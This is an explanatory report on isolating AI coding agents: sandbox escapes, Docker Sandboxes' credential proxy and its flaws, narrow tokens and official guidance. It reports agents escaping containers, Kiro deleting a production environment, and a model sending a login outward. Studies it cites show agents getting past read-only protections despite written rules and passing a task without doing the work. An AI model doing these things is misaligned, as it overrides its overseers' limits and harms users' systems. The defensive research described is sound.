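Cohen and colleagues argue that a sandbox isn't enough on its own, but they still recommend one that blocks everything by default. Anthropic had reported in May that standard isolation tools had held up across its products, and that the flaws were in what its engineers had built around them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* similarly attributes the July cases to too much trust in the agent by the systems around it.

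Almost any escape can be described this way afterwards, so the reply needs a test. One test is whether the same sandbox would have held if it had shared less with the agent, or if the programs outside had trusted the agent's output less.

| Failure | What gave way | Does the reply fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's allowlist | A check on the names of commands | No, because the check was itself the barrier |
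| Pillar's four cases of trusted files | Programs outside the sandbox ran files the agent had written | Yes |
| Docker within the agent's reach | A local service with more rights than the agent | Yes |
| Codex's list of safe commands | A check on the names of commands | No, for the same reason as with Cursor |
| Antigravity's sandbox on macOS | The sandbox's own rules | No |
| Cowork's shared disk | A flaw in Linux, then the disk behind it | Mostly |
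| OpenAI's test models | A flaw in a permitted service | Mostly |
| Uploads from Cowork | A permission that covered every Anthropic account | Yes |

The January flaw in Cursor is evidence against relying on the names of commands, though Pillar calls it a sandbox bypass. Antigravity is the clearest case of a sandbox itself being at fault. Its rules allowed anything their authors had forgotten to forbid. Sharing less wouldn't have fixed that, so the sandbox would need new rules that block everything by default.

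Cowork is a mixed case because a standard component, the Linux kernel, did fail. But if the virtual machine had contained only the connected folder, administrator rights would have given the agent access to few more of the user's files. OpenAI's case is mixed too. The service had a flaw, but it gave the models a route to the internet only because the service had a connection that they lacked.

Even where the reply applies, it is only partly reassuring, because a sandbox that shares nothing is useless to a programmer. Alice's agent has to write in her project, and someone will eventually run what it wrote. Vendors can reduce the places where programs outside the sandbox trust the agent's work, but they can't remove them all.

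Without a sandbox, Alice would have to rely on the model's judgement and her own. In February 2026, Anthropic tested both in an internal exercise. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a request to send the employee's cloud login to an outside address. Claude sent it in 24 of 25 attempts. Since the request came from the user, the model had little reason to treat it as an attack. A sandbox that blocked unknown addresses would probably have stopped the login from leaving, even with one of July's flaws, because the prompt contained no attempt to escape the sandbox.

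## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach: Docker Sandboxes

A sandbox on Alice's laptop limits which files the agent can access there, but her credentials also work elsewhere. If the agent can use her GitHub token, it can change things on GitHub's servers even if it can't access files outside the project folder.

In December 2025, an engineer at AWS asked Amazon's coding agent Kiro to fix a minor bug in Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend. Kiro had an operator's permissions and deleted the whole production environment to rebuild it, according to Docker's account in @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026). Cost Explorer was down for 13 hours in a Chinese region. AWS then required a second person to review any change AI makes to production. As with Replit's deleted database, a sandbox around the engineer's files wouldn't have helped.

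Stolen tokens can also expose secrets that were never on the victim's laptop. The Nx attackers exposed such secrets when they made victims' private repositories public, as @IT's *手元のAIエージェントを乗っ取る「AI遠隔操作」の手口 開発環境を守る5つの対策* points out.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex in a small virtual machine and is designed to keep the user's credentials outside it.

### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

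The kernel is the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and what each program may do. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, called the host. A flaw in that kernel can therefore let a program escape the container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Docker uses microVMs, which leave out most of the simulated hardware and so need less memory and start faster than full virtual machines.

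| | Container | MicroVM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The host's | Its own | Its own |
| Simulated hardware | None | A few devices | A whole computer |
| Host files | The folders the user attaches | The folders the user attaches | The folders the user attaches |
| Usual ways out | A flaw in the shared kernel, or a careless setting | A flaw in the hypervisor or in something shared | The same, with more simulated devices to attack |

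Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that containers don't suit agents. Developers normally build a container and leave it unchanged while it runs, but an agent needs to install packages, modify files and start databases straight away. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument, but NVIDIA also recommends giving an agent a separate kernel, using either kind of virtual machine.

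Agents often need to run Docker itself. Docker Sandboxes runs a separate Docker Engine inside each microVM to keep agents away from the Docker program on the host, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*. Pillar reported in July that other agents could get around their sandboxes through the host's Docker program. Inside the microVM, the agent has administrator rights and can install any software, because the sandbox isolates the whole microVM rather than restricting individual commands.

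Alice still has to share her project. By default, the agent edits the real files on her laptop, including git hooks and build scripts that she might later run outside the sandbox. With the `--clone` option, the agent gets a read-only view of the repository and works on a private copy, so she gets its changes only when she fetches them. Either way, the agent can read a `.env` file in the project folder, and a credential proxy doesn't protect passwords stored there.

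A separate kernel also doesn't make the connections to the host safe. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists 12 vulnerabilities in the product for 2026, as of mid-November. None was in the separation between the kernels, and most were in the parts that pass files, network traffic or credentials into or out of the sandbox. The most severe, disclosed in September, was in folder sharing on macOS. It let malicious code in a sandbox read or change files elsewhere on the Mac, much like the flaw in Claude Cowork.

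### One request through the credential proxy

Docker Sandboxes blocks outbound connections unless a rule allows them, but the default rules are fairly broad. Docker warns that `*.googleapis.com`, for example, covers many Google services besides AI, and advises users to remove entries they don't need. An allowlist also has to cover every kind of traffic. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), until Docker fixed a flaw disclosed in June 2026, code in a sandbox could bypass the list by sending data out through DNS lookups, which turn website names into numerical addresses.

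Permitted web traffic passes through a proxy on the host, which also handles credentials. Suppose Alice stores an Anthropic API key by typing `sbx secret set anthropic` on her laptop. On a Mac, the key goes into the system's Keychain. She then starts Claude Code in a sandbox and asks it to repair her test. Docker's *Architecture* traces what happens to such a request:

1. Claude Code prepares a request to `api.anthropic.com` that contains `auth.ts`. Where the API key belongs, it puts a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`, because that is the only value it has.
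2. The request leaves the microVM and reaches the proxy.
3. The proxy checks whether the network policy permits this address.
4. The proxy gets the real key from the host.
5. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request to Anthropic.
6. Anthropic's reply comes back through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

DZone's *Docker Sandbox Isolation Story* describes a user's test in which a search of the sandbox's environment variables for keys, tokens and passwords found nothing, although the agent was making authenticated requests throughout. When somebody logs in to Claude from inside a sandbox, the session token also stays on the host, according to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI*.

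A service might still send a secret back, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. If a user set up the secret themselves instead of through a built-in service, Docker's proxy masks any copy it recognises in the reply. Docker warns that the proxy can't recognise every form a secret might take.

Replacing the credential also helps against uploads to an attacker's account at an approved address, as in the Claude Cowork case. A proxy that always inserts Alice's key would send the upload to her account instead. But stack.watch lists an October flaw in Docker's proxy. Code in the sandbox could add a second credential that the proxy failed to remove, so a request might still reach an attacker's account.

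### Using a key without having it

Someone who steals an API key can use it from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it. The proxy makes the key much harder to steal, but the agent can still use a key it can't read. If hostile text leads Alice's agent to request the deletion of a GitHub branch, the proxy adds her token to that request just as it would to a legitimate one.

Docker protects SSH keys in a similar way. Many developers use an SSH agent, a program (unrelated to AI agents) that holds their keys and signs login requests. By default, Docker gives the sandbox access to this program, although newer agent packages also have to request it. Programs in the sandbox can then ask for signatures while they run but can't copy the key, as @IT explains in its summary of an August 2026 Docker post. An SSH connection also needs a network rule for its address and port.

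The agent can use Alice's credentials only during the session, but the effects may last longer. A commit that the agent signed with her key still has a valid signature the next day. If a token has enough permissions, the agent can also use it to create another way in, such as a new SSH key on her GitHub account, which keeps working after she deletes the sandbox.

One remedy is to remove the credential before the risky step. In an example from Vercel, which offers a similar proxy for its own sandboxes, a program downloads a private repository with a GitHub token, then removes the token and blocks the network before running untrusted code. This works well for running tests but is less useful for a coding agent that needs to contact its model throughout the session, though the GitHub token could still be removed.

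### The flaw that Docker fixed on November 30

Docker Sandboxes can also run agents that other people have packaged as kits. A kit specifies how to install and start the agent, which addresses it needs to reach, and which credentials the proxy should add to its requests. When Alice first runs someone else's kit, Docker asks her to approve the credentials and the domains that may receive them. In August 2026, Docker's *Manage credentials* stated that Docker would ask again if a kit requested domains she hadn't approved.

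From version 0.43.0, Docker Sandboxes didn't reliably protect credentials. After the first approval, it checked only whether the user had approved the service, such as Anthropic, not where the key was going, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a BleepingComputer report. If somebody changed the kit to name their own server, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the user again. The log recorded an allowed connection but didn't show that the proxy had added a key.

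Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw (CVE-2026-136998) and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential. According to PCQuest, the flaw affected 13 service integrations that shared the same code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Google. PCQuest adds that the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on November 30. The December 3 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* describes the stricter behaviour without mentioning the flaw. Docker now keeps separate lists of approved domains for API keys and for the tokens users get by signing in. Approving a domain on one list doesn't approve it on the other, and Docker treats a record with no approved domains as no approval.

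No code had to escape the microVM for this attack to work. As in several of the July findings, a trusted program outside the sandbox acted on instructions from a less trusted source. The attacker did need control of a kit the user had already approved, for example by taking over its publisher's account. By default, Docker accepts kits only from its own registry, Docker Hub, but that wouldn't stop a malicious update to a kit already published there.

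People who ran other publishers' kits on an affected version should update and check the log for unfamiliar addresses. They can't tell from the log whether a key was sent out, so it's safer to replace the keys too. The harm a stolen key could have done depends on its permissions, which Docker's proxy doesn't control.

### A GitHub token for one repair

Suppose Alice wants the agent to push its fix to GitHub and open a pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. Docker suggests a one-command setup that reuses the token from GitHub's command-line program. But that token normally works for every repository Alice can access, far more than this job needs.

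She can instead create what GitHub calls a fine-grained personal access token. She selects the one repository, allows reading and writing of its contents and pull requests, and sets the token to expire the next day. She leaves everything else off, including the right to administer the repository or edit its workflow files, which control what GitHub runs automatically. Then she stores the token for a single sandbox:

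```console
$ sbx secret set github --sandbox fix-auth-test
```

Docker prompts her for the token and uses it in this sandbox in place of any general GitHub token she has stored. She should also turn off SSH forwarding, or at least not allow SSH connections to GitHub. Otherwise the agent could push using her SSH key, which may work for all her repositories.

Now suppose a comment in a downloaded test file takes over the agent:

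| What the injected agent tries | With the command-line program's token | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Read this repository and its history | Works | Works |
| Read Alice's other private repositories | Works | Fails |
| Push code to this repository | Works | Works, unless the branch's rules forbid it |
| Approve a colleague's pull request in Alice's name | Works in any repository where she can review | Works in this repository |
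| Publish stolen files in a new public repository | Works | Fails |
| Make a private repository public | Works where Alice is an administrator | Fails |
| Act on GitHub next week | Works if the sandbox is still running | Fails |

The narrow token would block the two routes that GitLost and the Nx malware relied on, which were reading an unrelated private repository and creating a public one. But the agent still has to push code, and that is probably the most dangerous thing it can still do. Many projects run their tests on GitHub after every push. The agent's version of `auth.test.ts` would then run there, with access to any passwords the job receives, before a colleague has looked at it. Requiring a review before merging protects the main branch but not those passwords. The team can keep passwords out of test jobs or require a person to approve any job that uses them.

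An experiment at Stony Brook University suggests that a token's permissions matter more than a short lifetime, at least against automated theft. Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 Docker images, packaged copies of software, that contained decoy API keys. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first 100 images, the median time until somebody used an AWS key was 51 seconds, and every key was used within 15 minutes. A token that lasts an hour would still have been valid by then.

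The thieves who took the OpenAI keys were more patient, testing them soon after publication and then mostly waiting. About a month after the last upload, someone used a single key to empty an account in less than a day. The researchers suspect that the thieves had been reselling the keys. If the keys had expired after a day, that loss would not have happened. The researchers also restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody used those keys to run a model.

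GitHub sets the lifetime of a personal token in days, but a company can get tokens that last one hour by setting up a GitHub App, which is an identity for software. When the proxy needs one of these tokens, Docker can run a command on the host to fetch it, and by default reuses the result for 55 minutes. The command's script runs outside the sandbox with Alice's permissions, so it must be stored somewhere the sandbox can't write.

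### Build jobs, agent accounts and databases

GitHub gives each automated build or test job its own token, which works only in that job's repository and expires when the job ends. A team can restrict it further in the workflow file:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
```

With this setting, a hostile test could use the token to read the repository but not to change it. Jobs that release software often need access to a cloud account too. A team can avoid storing a permanent password for this by having GitHub issue a signed statement of the job's repository and branch, which the cloud service exchanges for temporary credentials. The cloud service should check the branch as well as the repository, because otherwise a job on the agent's unreviewed branch may get the same access as a release from the main branch.

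Even if Alice gives the agent a narrow personal token, anything it does with that token appears under her name, including approvals of other people's work. If the agent has its own account, her colleagues can see which changes it made, and an administrator can shut it out without locking Alice out too. @IT reports that Docker sees the lack of a limited identity as the underlying problem with coding agents. The Kiro case fits this diagnosis, since an account without the right to delete production couldn't have caused the outage. But somebody has to manage these accounts, and an attacker could steal the permanent key to a forgotten one.

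Databases are harder to protect with a credential proxy. Docker's proxy puts credentials into web requests, but most databases use other protocols. Alice may therefore have to put the database password inside the sandbox, where the agent can read it, so the limits have to come from the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator could create an account, called a role, that can read one table:

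```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_read LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON appointments TO agent_read;
```

This kind of role would have protected Lemkin's records on Replit if it had been the agent's only login, but it doesn't keep records private. At the firm that makes hospital software, an agent that can read every appointment can also send them all to the model's provider. The firm could let the role read only a version of the table without names and medical details, or give the agent a test database of invented patients.

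The administrator also has to check for indirect ways to write to the database. PostgreSQL can store small programs, called functions, that run with their owner's rights. A role with read-only access to tables might still change them by calling such a function.

### Authorization for MCP servers

An MCP server usually has its own credentials. If Alice's agent fetches bug reports from the company's issue tracker through one, the server has to log in to the tracker. Docker keeps these credentials on the host, in a program called the MCP gateway, and the agent sends its requests to the gateway.

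A local MCP server needs more caution because it runs on Alice's laptop, outside the microVM and with her permissions. Her agent can't open `~/.ssh` from inside the sandbox, but if she has registered a local server that reads files, the agent could open the folder through that server. Docker advises users to treat local MCP servers as trusted programs.

The MCP specification describes an optional authorization process for remote servers. It is based on OAuth, a standard that lets a program access an account on another service without the account's password. When the agent's software first contacts the issue tracker's MCP server, the server refuses the request and directs the software to a sign-in service. Alice signs in through her browser and approves permissions, such as reading issues. The sign-in service issues an access token, which the software attaches to later requests.

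The June 2025 version of the specification requires the software to specify which server a token is for, and each server to reject tokens meant for a different one. It also forbids a server from passing Alice's token on to another service. If the company's other services correctly reject tokens that weren't meant for them, a malicious MCP server can't use the token it receives to log in to them as Alice.

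These rules restrict where a token works, but an injected agent can still use every tool the token permits. If Alice approved both reading and writing issues, the agent could post her source code in an issue that outsiders can see. The agent only needs to read the bug report to make the repair, so she should approve only reading. Some services offer a single permission for both, but a company that uses Docker's gateway can set a policy that refuses tool calls that create or edit issues.

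## A locked-down environment in use: what it stops and what it costs

Limits on files, network access and credentials also interfere with legitimate work. A package may come from a site that isn't on the allowlist, or an installer may need a folder the agent can't write to. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this interference in *Permission Denied*. They work at Accomplish AI, whose researchers found the flaw in Claude Cowork's virtual machine.

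### The test environment

The researchers tested 12 models, each in a fixed harness. OpenAI's three models ran in Codex, Anthropic's four in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and four Chinese models in Terminus-2. The models worked on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which are command-line jobs such as repairing a git repository, compiling software or setting up a web server. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for a total of 9,612 runs. The researchers used the benchmark's own checks to grade each run and also added up the model fees.

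At the first level, the agent had administrator rights and could write and connect anywhere. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third added limits on files and the network. The agent could write only to its working folders, temporary folders and the harness's own folders, and the operating system's folders were read-only.

All network traffic at the third level had to go through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 permitted domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. The proxy also allowed the address of the harness's own provider. It answered requests for any other site with an ordinary "403" error, and a firewall rejected connections that bypassed the proxy. The agent couldn't reconfigure the proxy, which ran under the administrator account. The researchers chose not to add sites for particular tasks, although the official solutions use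 21 domains that weren't on the list.

The environment also blocked private addresses, which computers use within a home or company network, and the address where cloud servers get their credentials. Its proxy, like Claude Code's, checked the numerical address behind each permitted name.

Before each agent started, a set of checks tested the restrictions. Some confirmed that forbidden actions failed, others tried common ways around the limits, and the rest confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required check failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again in a fresh environment.

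Nobody told the agents about any of this. They found out from the error messages.

### What the restrictions cost

At the strictest level, all 12 models passed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The table gives the share of runs that passed for six of them and the average for all 12. The last column compares the cost at the strictest level with the cost without restrictions.

| Model | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest level | Change in cost |
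|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | +33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Average of all 12 | 74% | 61% | 59% | +41% |

Most of the loss came from taking away administrator rights. The file and network limits added only about two points to the loss on average, and four models did slightly better with them, which is probably chance. The network limits might have had a larger effect if the researchers had tested them alone, because an agent that can't install a system package has less reason to download one. Still, the results support using a set-up like Docker's microVM, where the agent keeps administrator rights inside a machine that Alice can delete, although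 the study didn't test one.

Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible. Six require the agent to write to a protected folder, and the seventh needs a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of allowed sites. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop came from 32 tasks whose official solution no longer worked under the restrictions. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and their average cost rose to 2.6 times what it had been. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, success barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%).

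Before Alice lets an agent work on a real project in a sandbox, she can run her usual build and tests there herself. If they pass, the restrictions probably won't cause her much trouble.

When the agents ran into a limit, they rarely stopped early, and instead kept going until they ran out of time or produced something that failed the checks. One task required a package for the statistics program R, and in 31 of 36 runs the proxy blocked the main site for R packages. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in a permitted Ubuntu repository. Nearly all then calculated the right values. But every run failed because the agents had installed the package where only their own script could find it, a problem a developer would discover only when trying to use the result.

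A blocked agent can also submit an answer without doing the work. In 13 runs of the Hugging Face task, the model submitted the correct token count and passed. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the proxy refused the download and the agent counted nothing. The model may have memorised the number from its training data, but there is no way to confirm this from the record.

### What the study leaves open

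Locking down the environment probably hinders an ordinary project less than these averages suggest. Terminal-Bench tasks often start in a nearly empty container and require unusual software, while Alice's project already has its packages installed. The agents in the study also had nobody to ask, whereas Alice could add a missing site in a few seconds if she noticed that the agent needed it.

The benchmark includes no colleagues, deadlines or internal services, so it can't measure how much time a team would spend maintaining the restrictions. Three attempts per task are too few to rank models that scored similarly, and stronger models have come out since. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72% of unrestricted runs in Codex but only 35% in Grok Build.

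The researchers measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not how well they protect anything. The strictest level let the agent read files anywhere on the machine. It also allowed connections to Amazon's cloud storage and to GitHub, the route the Nx attackers used.

### When an agent meets a refusal

Davidovich and colleagues can't say how often agents would have kept to the rules by choice, because the environment blocked forbidden actions. They counted the blocked actions instead. At the strictest level, the agent ran into a limit at least once in 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records, about a third. Nine in ten blocked actions were network connections, and the researchers estimate that 62% of those went to a destination that the proxy had already refused in the same run. Package installers retry automatically, so these repeated attempts are weak evidence that the model itself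 kept trying.

Many agents looked for a permitted substitute. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from such substitutes, for example compiling tools that the agent couldn't install. A developer would usually be happy with that, but not with an agent removing the protection. To see how often a model does remove it, one has to test the model where nothing prevents that.

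Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested models by continuing 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public collection. A second model played the user and made up the results of commands. In one scenario, the model under test had to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Three models each got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs.

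A file might be read-only by mistake, so this could pass for a helpful repair. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs. In one of those runs, Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule in its reasoning and then looked for a way around it.

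*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) similarly reports that Claude Code took no out-of-scope actions when the prompt stated what the user had authorised, but took them in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement. Writing down what an agent may do is worth the five minutes it takes.

A rules file can also backfire. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. One rule asked for a safeguard against duplicate requests, which the tasks didn't call for, and another told the agents to do exactly what the task asked. Codex followed the first rule, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three followed the task, and their scores fell only slightly.

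Dhuri also gave three of the agents opportunities to take forbidden actions and placed a filter in front of the service they used. In 90 steps behind the filter, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the filter blocked every attempt. This is a small study by one person, and a scripting error kept Dhuri from testing whether the rules file alone would have prevented the attempts. Still, even rare attempts matter when one could delete a database.

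### NVIDIA's required and recommended controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses, divides its controls for coding agents into mandatory and recommended. The team assumes that hostile text will sometimes take over the model.

| Control | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block connections except to known-good addresses | Mandatory | Stops an attacker from taking data out or controlling the machine remotely |
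| Block writing outside the workspace | Mandatory | Keeps the agent from planting code that runs later, outside the sandbox |
| Block changes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Hooks, skills and local MCP servers often run outside the sandbox |
| Block reading outside the workspace | Recommended | Makes it harder to explore the machine and find secrets |
| Put the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox | Recommended | Covers hooks and MCP servers as well as shell commands |
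| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limits the damage from a flaw in the kernel |
| Ask again for every exception to the isolation | Recommended | One approval shouldn't cover later actions that nobody has checked |
| Supply secrets from outside the sandbox | Recommended | Keeps keys away from the agent |
| Delete or renew the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Code and secrets otherwise pile up in it |

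The strictest level in the Accomplish AI study would fail the third mandatory control, because the agent could write to folders such as `~/.claude`. That hardly matters in a test container that disappears after the run, but it would matter on Alice's laptop.

For anyone who handles a client's data, read limits and a credential proxy seem as necessary as the first three controls. NVIDIA presumably treats read limits as optional because stolen data can't leave when the network is closed, but few developers can close it completely, and the model's provider receives whatever the agent reads.

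NVIDIA also suggests an order for exceptions that should reduce approval prompts. A company first sets bans that users cannot override. The agent can then work freely inside the workspace, except on configuration files. Specific exceptions follow, such as permission to read a particular SSH key, and the user decides everything else case by case.

### Official guidance

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends many of the same measures as NVIDIA, including minimal permissions, isolation and an approved list of tools. It also recommends a separate identity for each agent and logs that agents can't change.

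The agencies go further than NVIDIA in limiting which tasks agents should do, telling organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive ones. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a lot of what developers already do with coding agents, though a company can come closer to following it by removing sensitive data from the project.

Two other recommendations are harder to carry out. The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, but the agents in the Accomplish AI study mostly carried on after a refusal. The agencies also want people to approve important steps, but Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission prompt they get.

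The study's restrictions are loosely based on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. More detailed official rules may follow, because NIST is working on versions of the catalogue for AI systems. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents.

### Three set-ups

The right limits depend on what the agent can damage and who writes the text it reads. These choices draw on the controls above and the cases in earlier sections.

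| | Private side project | Company team with customer data | Build job that reads outside contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Personal plan with training turned off | Company account under commercial terms, with ZDR or storage in its own cloud if contracts require it | Paid API key that only this job uses |
| Files | Writing only in the project; the rest of the home folder unreadable | A microVM with a private copy of one repository and no real customer records | A new virtual machine for each job, with only the public repository |
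| Network | The model and one package registry | The model, the code host and the company's package server | The model only |
| Credentials | None for shell commands | A one-day token for one repository, added by a proxy | A read-only job token; a proxy adds the model key |
| Still needs approval | New sites, commands outside the sandbox, publishing | New sites, merging, changes to production | Public comments and every change to the code |

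Suppose Alice runs a recipe website in her spare time. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and approve what they do. Using an agent on the recipe site fits that advice well, provided the agent can't reach her other files.

Claude Code's own sandbox is enough while she is watching, as long as the permission rules for the built-in tools match it. For overnight runs, she should put the whole program in a container. Either way, she needs a backup that the agent can't write to.

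The main inconvenience is that she has to push code from her own terminal and occasionally allow another site. She still depends on the provider to keep its promises and on the tool's maker to avoid excessive uploads like ZCode's. Hostile code in the project can still run with all her permissions if she starts it outside the sandbox.

**The team with customer data.** The firm that makes hospital software should start by giving the agent invented patient records. Prompts should then not normally contain real ones, and a leak would do much less harm. The contract with the provider still matters because somebody will eventually paste a real record into a bug report.

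The firm should also block private addresses, as the researchers did, so that the agent can't reach internal databases. The firm's package server probably has a private address too, so it needs a narrow exception. An administrator should manage these settings, since a developer in a hurry will be tempted to loosen them.

Some bugs appear only with real data, and a developer will have to investigate those without the agent. Someone has to maintain the list of sites and the invented records. The firm should also budget for higher model costs, particularly for work that installs unusual software.

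A hijacked agent could still put a subtle flaw in a pull request that a reviewer misses. The agent could also send the source code out through the code host if the proxy lets it use an attacker's account there. The isolation itself can also fail. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the mechanism that isolates an agent from the policy on what it may reach, and notes that no policy can protect against a flaw in the mechanism. It reports an incident at OpenAI in which agents used a known Linux kernel flaw to escape a container. The microVM's separate kernel makes this harder, but the firm still has to install updates promptly.

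An open-source project might run an agent in a build job to sort bug reports and comment on code that strangers send in. Nobody watches the agent while it runs, and anyone can write what it reads, so the maintainers should assume that some of the text is hostile. They should install the job's packages in advance so that it can run without internet access.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a similar problem, in which an agent has to upload a report but hostile text tells it to include a secret. They observed no harm from attacks in a strict sandbox, but the agent finished only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When a program outside the sandbox sent approved requests for the agent, both the uploads and the theft of the secret worked again. A filter that looked for the secret caught some attempts, but two attacks got past it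 by changing the form of the text.

Giving the job no secrets is therefore safer than filtering its output. The proxy keeps the model key outside the job, and a public repository contains nothing confidential. The maintainers can then split the work, much as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends with its "Reader" and "Actuator" roles. The agent reads the contribution and suggests a label or a comment. A second, ordinary program can apply the label if it is on a short list of allowed labels, while a maintainer approves comments and code changes.

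Contributors may wait a day for a reply that the agent wrote in a minute, which removes much of the appeal of automation. The agent also can't run tests that need a password or consult the organisation's private code. An attacker can still influence the agent's suggestion, for instance by getting it to describe a harmful change as safe. A maintainer who has read 200 accurate summaries may not look closely at the next one.
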